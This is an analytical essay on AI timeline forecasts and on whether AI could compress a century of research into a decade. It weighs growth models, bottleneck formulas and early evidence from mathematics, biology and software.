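On 10 November the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in response to METR's study. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. By that estimate, the real world is five months ahead of the scenario.

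The forecasters focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expects the fastest progress, gave an even chance of SAR before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

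They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such a system would meet nearly every definition of AGI that leaves out physical work. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | How it works | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent growth in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
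| Labour uplift | Extends staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how much work AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growing benefit to research from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that software progress alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
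| Filtered model | Keeps only those runs of the group's earlier model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods draw on overlapping evidence from one company. Two of them also use the self-reports that METR considered very weak.

The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curve. By Anthropic's figures, the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 per cent in November 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is how new technologies often spread, passes 90 per cent in January 2027. Neither curve predicts when a company could do without people, because the last few per cent of the work may contain the decisions that determine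 whether the rest is worth doing, and researchers who hand over their old tasks will find new ones.

### A model that did not see this coming

The earlier version of the group's model had given the observed acceleration a very low probability. Less than three months before the update, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, the probability of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November was under 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues report this prominently and considered several explanations for the error, including wrong settings and flaws in the model's structure, but reached no strong conclusion.

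This creates a particular problem for the filtered forecast. The group produced it by keeping only the few simulated futures that matched the new evidence. Those futures are unusual by the model's own standards, and nearly all of them lead to a very fast takeover of research. Filtering is a sensible correction if the model's settings were wrong, but if its structure was wrong, the surviving runs may have matched the November figure by accident and be of little use for predicting 2027.

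When the group also required a modest acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because runs that match both figures tend to show slower growth. The update does not fully account for METR's uncertainty either. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24 times, which would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to thezvi.

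Other informed people had also expected less. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to greatly accelerate progress. Thezvi was surprised mainly by how many people found METR's result surprising, since the companies' staff had been saying much the same for months. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear, but sees full recursive self-improvement within a year as a natural extrapolation.

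Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion. That confidence is hard to justify so soon after a miss they could not explain, even though they had erred by being too cautious. Their shortest forecast will be the easiest to check. If Anthropic and its rivals still depend on their human researchers after February 2027, that will count against the filtered model, but it will provide little evidence about the methods that put SAR at the end of the year.

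## How AGI could compress a century into a decade

An AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers would speed up AI development, but it would not by itself cure a disease or design a better battery. To compress a century of progress into a decade, AI would have to speed up research in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would, because AI's research effort is growing so fast that enough would remain for this speedup even after very large losses. Amodei estimates a similar speed for biology by asking how much difference more intelligence would make to the field's most important discoveries.

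### MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, while the effective number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by how many people, working remotely, would make the same contribution. They get the 25-fold figure because the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and a model of any given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and within three years a better model cost about $0.04. The theoretical support for the tenfold figure is weaker. At one of the conversion rates in the paper's footnotes, running costs would fall only about threefold a year and AI's research effort would grow about eightfold.

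A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times 4 per cent. This compares growth rates, so AI could still be doing very little of the world's research, but it would catch up suddenly. If AI's research effort started at a thousandth of people's, it would reach 2.5 per cent of theirs after one year, 62 per cent after two and more than 15 times theirs after three.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. They then consider the following decade. In their conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, AI does not set off a feedback loop in its own development, and the other trends have slowed. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. In their aggressive case it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold.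 (They also give ten billion-fold for the lower figure, but that doesn't match their own growth rates.)

Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by applying the research equation from the previous section to the whole economy. A is now the level of technology, measured by how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and E is total research effort. They set λ, which controls how much extra effort helps, at 0.75, and β, which controls how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. With this β, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by about 5.3 if effort stays the same. When effort grows 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year (0.75 × 4 / 2.4), which is their baseline for ordinary progress.

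For progress to become ten times as fast immediately, effort has to rise 21.5-fold (10 to the power of 1/0.75). It must then grow about 40 per cent a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. By the end of the decade, effort would be about 620 times its starting level, which is close to the 600 above only by coincidence.

In the conservative case, effort grows ten million-fold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress. Solving their equation exactly, with effort growing at a steady rate, gives slightly less favourable results. That increase would produce about 280 years of progress, and a century of progress would require only about a 2,700-fold increase.

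Research also needs laboratories and people to run the equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a 70 per cent weight in research, based on labour's share of research spending. They calculate that the initial jump would have to be 3.7 times larger if nothing else grew. They round this factor up to ten and conclude that a 10,000-fold increase in AI's effort would be enough.

### The assumption that matters most

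This conclusion would hold even if the growth rates were badly wrong. Growth could fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year and still provide the 10,000-fold increase.

The argument depends much less on the exact value of λ than on whether λ stays constant. If λ were only 0.28, doubling the effort would make progress about 21 per cent faster. With β adjusted to fit the same history, and without the allowance for laboratories, the conservative case would still produce about a century of progress. But λ might shrink as effort grows, which would undermine the argument. Research effort has risen only about 20-fold since 1930, while the pace of progress stayed roughly constant, so a ten million-fold increase is far outside the range of the evidence.

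MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this possibility in a footnote, crediting the economist Philip Trammell. In his version, each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount to the speed of progress instead of multiplying it. This could happen if AI researchers quickly finished the work they could do in parallel and then had to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case for a compressed century "no longer seems clear".

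The argument for a century of progress in a decade is weaker than its proponents suggest, because progress would reach the speed they cite only at the end of the decade. If effort grew at a steady rate, the average would be about seven years of progress per year, or 70 years in the decade. Ideas getting harder to find would lower that estimate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments, get more out of old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. This would help where adding more parallel work no longer does, but they don't estimate by how much.

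### Amodei's argument

Amodei asks how much faster a task would go if more intelligence were available, and what would then hold it back. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, and introduces it with the example of an air force that has too few planes and so gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He imagines abundant intelligence as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the millions of fast copies in his definition of powerful AI.

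He thinks the returns would be high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, biologists could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many breakthroughs came from small projects that few people thought promising, which suggests that money was not the main constraint. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

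The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks because we can pick out the one connection that mattered only in hindsight, and nobody knows how many useless ones a genius would have pursued first.

Amodei's estimate also requires the rest of biology to speed up as much as major discoveries do. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast while the other half continues as before, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), making 55 years of progress in ten. He reaches a hundred years because he believes almost everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

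MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation offers a rough check on Amodei's tenfold figure. They put the number of human researchers at about ten million. Two million copies of an AI working at ten times human speed would add the effort of 20 million people, making progress 2.3 times as fast at first. At 100 times human speed, the copies would add the effort of 200 million people and make progress 9.8 times as fast. Reaching tenfold therefore requires the top of Amodei's range for speed. But the equation treats each copy as an ordinary researcher, while Amodei assumes the copies are smarter than Nobel Prize winners.

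Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years, as Fortune (2026) reported. If it arrived at the start of 2028, the ten years he describes would end at the start of 2038.

### What an average of ten requires

The speed multiple can vary a great deal during the decade and still average 10. Each path below produces exactly a hundred years of progress.

| How speed changes | Speed at the end | Progress in years 1–5 | Progress in years 6–10 |
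|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 10 immediately | 10 | 50 years | 50 years |
| Rises in a straight line from 1 | 19 | 27.5 years | 72.5 years |
| Rises exponentially from 1 | 37 | 14 years | 86 years |
| Stays at 1 for three years, then jumps | 14 | 31 years | 69 years |
| Stays at 1 for three years, then rises exponentially | 57 | 7 years | 93 years |

On the exponential path without a delay, the speed of progress doubles about every 1.9 years. By the end, what used to take a year takes ten days, and more than half of the century's progress comes in the last two years. Anyone who checked after five years would find only 14 years of progress and might reasonably think the forecast was failing.

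After a three-year delay, speed would have to double every 1.2 years, because the delay would use up nearly a third of the decade but produce only 3 per cent of the progress.

### A hundred years of what?

All these multiples compare the future with a normal year, which is hard to define. US growth has been stable at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future*. An economy growing at that rate becomes about seven times as large in a century. Its percentage growth is the same every year, but the last year adds more than twice as much output as the average year, so a hundred more years that each added as much as the last one would add far more than the past century did.

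Counting scientific papers makes the problem worse, because "a century of papers" could mean the past century's or the next century's. Suppose the number published each year grows at 4 per cent, in line with the number of researchers. At today's rate, scientists would match the past century's papers in 25 years, so publishing that many in a decade would take 2.5 times today's rate. If the same growth continued, the next century's papers would equal about 1,260 years of output at today's rate, so publishing them in a decade would take an average of 126 times today's rate.

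MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this by using productivity, which they assume grows by the same percentage each year. That choice also matters, because research effort rose 20-fold after 1930 without making productivity grow faster. If the number of papers rose in line with effort, science would appear to have sped up enormously when measured by papers but not at all when measured by productivity.

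For medicine, Amodei suggests several other measures:

| Measure | Past pace | Another hundred years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Up 1.25 per cent a year | 3.5 times as high |
| Major discoveries in biology | About one a year | 100 discoveries |
| Life expectancy | From about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century | 110 if it gains 35 years again, 140 if it grows by the same proportion |
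| Cancer death rate | Down about 2 per cent a year | Down 87 per cent |

Amodei extrapolates the last century's gain in life expectancy proportionally and rounds the result up to 150 years. He acknowledges that much of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. He also notes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within the decade, people might not know it yet.

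He thinks that reductions in cancer of 95 per cent or more are possible. At the current rate of 2 per cent a year, a 95 per cent reduction would take about 148 years, so achieving it in ten would require progress about 15 times as fast.

### When growth speeds up

Economic growth has accelerated before. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Both accelerations were much larger than tenfold, but we can infer little from them about whether the next one could happen within a decade.

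Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that in the original version of the growth model MacAskill and Moorhouse use, technology allowed the population to grow, and the larger population then produced more technology. An AI workforce could play the same role as the growing population, without the years it takes to raise and train people.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adapts the same kind of model to AI research and finds that that workforce has to become both larger and more capable. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, people still have to do the tasks it cannot, and they eventually limit growth. If it only becomes more capable, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and growth cannot remain exponential.

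Automating research may not be enough to keep growth in the whole economy accelerating. In a simple version of these models, where machines do all the research and their number grows with the economy, growth accelerates only if λ/β exceeds labour's share of income. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values give a λ/β of 0.31, while labour receives about two thirds of income. Growth would therefore keep accelerating only if machines also took over enough production to push labour's share below 31 per cent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a broader review, similarly concludes that automating research alone might not transform growth but that fully automating production would.

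Automating production matters so much because machines could build more machines without waiting for workers. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, land and other natural resources receive 5 per cent of income and machines eventually receive the rest. If productivity kept growing at 1.25 per cent a year, automating production would raise economic growth from about 1.9 to 25 per cent a year. But such an economy could become very rich mainly by making more of what it already makes, which would not provide the century of new technology that MacAskill and Moorhouse mean.

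Automating both at once can have a much larger effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one kind of research speed up others, as better software does for chip design. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together are stronger than the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

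Nobody expects infinite growth in reality, and Ord shows that it is harder to get even in theory than such models suggest. The time each AI takes to develop the next would have to shrink towards zero. If every generation took at least three months, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would always remain finite. Compressing a century of progress into a decade doesn't require infinite growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case assumes only ten years of rapid growth in AI's research effort, without a feedback loop in AI software.

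Agrawal, McHale and Oettl point out that economists are far from a consensus on how AI will affect growth. Jones thinks a large acceleration is quite possible, but that "weak links", the tasks machines still can't do, will delay it. For example, he says, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of these tasks.

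In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a discussion with the two economists.

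Their paper forecasts much slower growth than Davidson and colleagues' simulation. According to figures cited in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

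Too much automation might even slow discovery. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models new knowledge as the combination of existing ideas, which AI makes easier. But as AI does more of the work, researchers combine ideas that are closer together. Beyond a certain level of automation, the greater ease of combining ideas and the change in the amount of research no longer make up for this, and knowledge grows more slowly. The result comes from a numerical simulation, so it shows only that this could happen.

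## What could hold the speed-up back, and what has happened so far

Besides the weak links that Charles Jones describes, research has steps that take a fixed time whoever does them. A human cell in a dish needs about a day to divide, and a superintelligence would have to wait for it too. Faster thinking can produce a century of progress in a decade only if such steps are a small part of research, or if AI finds ways to avoid them. So far AI has increased some kinds of work severalfold, but outside mathematics there is little sign of a similar rise in finished results.

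### What thinking cannot hurry

Amodei names most of the obstacles himself. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and experiments on people can take years or decades. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Clinical trials are the clearest example of what could hold the speed-up back. A new drug normally goes through three stages before approval. In the first, researchers look for a safe dose in a few dozen people, which takes several months. The second tests, in perhaps a few hundred patients, whether the drug seems to work, and can take up to two years. The third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and takes one to four years. A drug that passes every stage without a pause needs roughly two to seven years. If researchers have to learn from each attempt before starting the next,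 they can complete about one to five attempts in a decade.

Amodei blames much of this on weak drugs. The average new cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so it takes a huge trial to show that it works. Suppose half of patients survive on the old treatment. A trial needs about 1,560 patients on each treatment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 55 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. If the new drug saves 90 per cent, the trial needs only about 20 on each. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would arguably have been enough. He expects very effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

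Covid was a favourable case, however, because it spread so fast that enough people in the placebo groups caught it within months. A trial of a drug against ageing could take decades, because even in a small trial researchers have to wait for the participants to grow old. Amodei hopes that researchers will find biological markers that show early whether ageing has slowed. They would still have to confirm that the markers predict longer lives.

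Biology has plenty of data, but a shortage of good data could also slow progress. When Amodei used to measure proteins with mass spectrometry, the results often didn't show which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell. Better analysis can't reliably recover these details if they were never recorded.

Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead even with excellent data. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only about 20 days.

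People and governments also have to agree to what researchers want to do. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would not break the law or harm anyone to get results sooner. He cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears.

Finally, many discoveries are useless until someone makes something from them. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) described GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Chemists can use its predictions to choose which materials to try, but they still have to make each one, test it and find a way to produce it in bulk. Amodei's list doesn't include production separately, though it does include the slow pace of work on hardware and materials. It also includes the laws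 of physics, which will eventually limit, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how much the slow steps matter:

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

S is the overall speed-up, f is the share of the work that cannot go any faster, and k is the speed-up of the rest. A project might last 100 weeks, 20 of them spent waiting for experiments. If AI does the other 80 weeks of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.8 weeks. The whole project then takes 20.8 weeks, so S is about 4.8.

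| Share that cannot speed up (f) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 9% | 5.5 | 10.1 | 11 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If the work that can be sped up runs 100 times as fast (k = 100), research as a whole becomes ten times as fast only if the remaining work took up no more than about 9 per cent of the original time. If k is 10, all of the work has to be sped up to reach the same result.

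Benjamin Jones reaches the same result as the top row. He cites his work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which suggests that progress in science follows the harmonic mean of how well researchers do each task, an average that depends mostly on the worst scores. By that measure, if AI did half the tasks in cancer research perfectly, instantly and for free, the field would move only twice as fast.

But that example leaves everyone working on the same tasks as before. The model in his earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), lets a laboratory move its budget to wherever it does most good. With the harmonic mean, and people doing everything at first, his equation reduces to:

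S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/√k)²

Now k is how many times as much work AI does per dollar as people do. If half the tasks become free and instant, the laboratory spends the money it saves on the other half, and the speed-up S is 4 instead of 2. With f at 20 per cent and k at 100, S is 12.8 instead of 4.8. With k still at 100, f needs to fall only to about 24 per cent for a tenfold speed-up.

The right formula depends on the bottleneck. The second formula fits when there are too few workers, because more money can hire technicians to run nine cell cultures side by side. The first fits when the work has to wait for a process to finish, since more money can't make one culture grow nine times as fast.

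Nobody seems to have measured f for science as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse give everything other than thinking a weight of 30 per cent in research. If we use that weight as f and set k to 100, the first formula gives a speed-up of 3.3 and the second 7.3. Larger speed-ups are possible in their own model because extra thinking can make up for scarce laboratories without any fixed limit.

### Can the slow part shrink?

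The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that f can change. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and AI to find ways around them later. It might replace animal experiments with tests on cells, or build better simulations so that fewer drugs fail in human trials. In the 100-week project, cutting the 20 weeks of waiting to five would raise the speed-up from 4.8 to about 17, whereas making AI think 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would raise it only to 5.0.

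A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, thinks even Amodei gives the bottlenecks too much weight. The commenter asks how anyone could be confident that they can't be sped up, when AI would put more thought into them than civilisation has yet given any subject. That is a fair objection to calling any particular delay permanent, but the ten-year claim depends on how quickly the delays would shrink, which the objection doesn't address.

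History gives some support to both sides. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from machines taking over more tasks, but this took 73 years and only kept growth at its usual pace.

If automation continues as it has in the past, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes in their model, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Their paper is still a draft, and they warn that the numbers may change. They had to use ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

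### Harder ideas

Steady progress can require more and more researchers. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same rate only because companies kept adding researchers.

People who expect a compressed century can accept this finding, which MacAskill and Moorhouse build into their model through β. If AI's research effort grew fivefold a year, as in their conservative case, it would grow 18-fold in less than two years. The finding counts more strongly against the assumption that a fixed team of AI researchers, however good, could keep up a tenfold pace for a decade.

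Better technology can also fail to speed up economic growth. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has not sped up. Charles Jones again attributes this to weak links. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, and in his model making it free and unlimited would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that replacing all cognitive labour would raise output by 19 per cent in one of his calculations, and predicts that such gains will take a few decades.

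The economist Daron Acemoglu is more pessimistic. In 2024 he multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the average cost saving on each, and concluded that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. Added to MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline of 1.25 per cent a year, Acemoglu's figure gives a speed multiple of less than 1.1, and Aghion and Bunel's gives about 1.6.

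Acemoglu's estimate is a poor guide to the effects of powerful AI, because AI can do a much larger share of tasks than it could in 2024. It also measures the benefit of doing existing work more cheaply, whereas the compressed century depends on new discoveries.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AGI is not a milestone*, think that adoption will take decades even if AI improves quickly. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. By this argument, a hospital should expect little gain from adding a chatbot to its existing routine.

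AI has some advantages over electricity. Customers can get a better model overnight without rebuilding anything, and an AI that could do a whole job might fit into an organisation much as a new employee does. Benjamin Jones also thinks AI may suit services such as medical diagnosis and legal drafting, which were hard to automate with earlier machines and now make up much of the economy.

Medicine may be an exception to slow adoption, as Amodei argues. Drugs take a long time to develop, but once regulators approve one that works, doctors usually prescribe it. Slow adoption is therefore a weaker objection to his forecast than to MacAskill and Moorhouse's. It is also a weaker objection to any version of the claim that counts discoveries instead of their effects.

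### Mathematics

Mathematics is probably the field AI would speed up first, because it needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

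In October 2025, OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found existing solutions that the list's keeper had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

Nobody yet knows how many of the new results are right. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main ones come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative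 who said about half the results had gone out without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

Even a correct proof may be hard to use. One senior mathematician found the manuscript on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor, according to a colleague's account in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to decide whether it checked the statement they cared about and what to do with the result.

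People could still do this checking in a field that moved ten times as fast. If mathematicians used to spend 18 weeks finding a proof and two weeks checking it, the share of time spent on checking, f, is 10 per cent, and finding the proof instantly would make the whole process ten times as fast. But if hundreds of proofs arrive together and the same few specialists have to read them, they must either drop other work or leave some proofs unchecked for longer.

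The results OpenAI published are the strongest evidence so far that AI can speed up a whole field. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, called the day of their release the start of "a new era". But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and Sutherland has asked it to release the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. The pace may also slow, because the model could work through the easier of the long-open questions first.

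### Drugs and laboratories

Biology, the subject of Amodei's forecast, has advanced much less. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes won its developers a Nobel Prize, but Benjamin Jones says they will not speed up the discovery of cancer drugs tenfold. A drug designer who knows a protein's shape still has to find a molecule that affects the protein, then test that molecule in cells, animals and people.

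AI-designed drugs have reached patients. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, and in 2025 reported encouraging results from a second-stage trial. The trial had only 71 patients, who took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, so the drug still needed a larger and longer trial. AI may well have shortened the time before the first trial, but the trials have so far run at the usual speed.

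Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied hands-on laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn a set of techniques, including those used to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading LLMs of mid-2025. Their only training was in safety and how to use an LLM.

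Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). These are too few successes to show much about whether LLMs helped. The LLM group got further on most intermediate steps, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

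The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches more than reading instructions.

The participants in this trial were beginners, and experts might gain much more because they can spot bad advice. The models tested are also more than a year old. The trial is good evidence that biology test scores overstated how much LLMs could help a person at a laboratory bench in 2025, but it shows little about what a scientist can do with GPT-6 Astra.

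### Software

Software should be an easier case, since programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many supposed non-users were probably using AI privately.

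| Stage of work | Output with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Putting k = 17.3 and S = 1.3 into the first bottleneck formula gives an f of about 75 per cent. This estimate is rough, because AI may write longer code for the same job, but it is far above the 9 per cent that a tenfold speed-up in software development would need. Anthropic's own research shows a milder version of the same pattern, with eight times as much code per engineer but only about a 1.7-fold acceleration attributable to AI.

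The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people need time to find the good ones, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. Its figures also average over tools that were improving quickly. If AI agents learn to review code as well as they write it, f could fall fast.

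### What a tenfold speed-up would look like

If the compressed century had already begun in every field, and had reached its average pace, it would be hard to miss.

| Measure | Ordinary pace | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Major discoveries in biology, by Amodei's count | About 1 a year | About 10 a year |
| New drugs approved in the US | About 50 a year | About 500 a year |
| Cancer death rate | Down 2 per cent a year | Down 18 per cent a year |
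| Transistors on a chip | Double about every two years | Double about every ten weeks |
| US income per person | Up 2 per cent a year | Up 22 per cent a year |

The last row matches what economists call explosive growth, which Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* defines as 20 per cent a year or more. None of the bottom four rows describes 2026.

This does not refute Amodei, whose ten years start only when powerful AI arrives, but it does mean that today's discoveries don't prove the decade has begun. Job losses wouldn't prove it either, because companies could replace office workers with AI that does the same work more cheaply and discovers nothing. Laboratories might even hire more people during a real speed-up, because somebody would have to run all the experiments that AI proposed.

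Approvals and death rates would also be slow to reflect a speed-up, since a drug that AI designs this year might not reach pharmacies until the 2030s. The number of drugs entering their first trials would rise sooner, but that could mean only that AI had made candidate drugs easier to produce, as it has with code. A sharp rise in the number that pass second-stage trials would be better evidence, because those trials are usually the first to test whether a drug works in patients.

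## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by almost a century. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every human job by 2116, while the AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded and who answered them. Most forecasters have recently underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but it is less clear that they expect AGI too late.

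### How a survey becomes a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading conferences or journals. It was the third in a series of surveys that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines.

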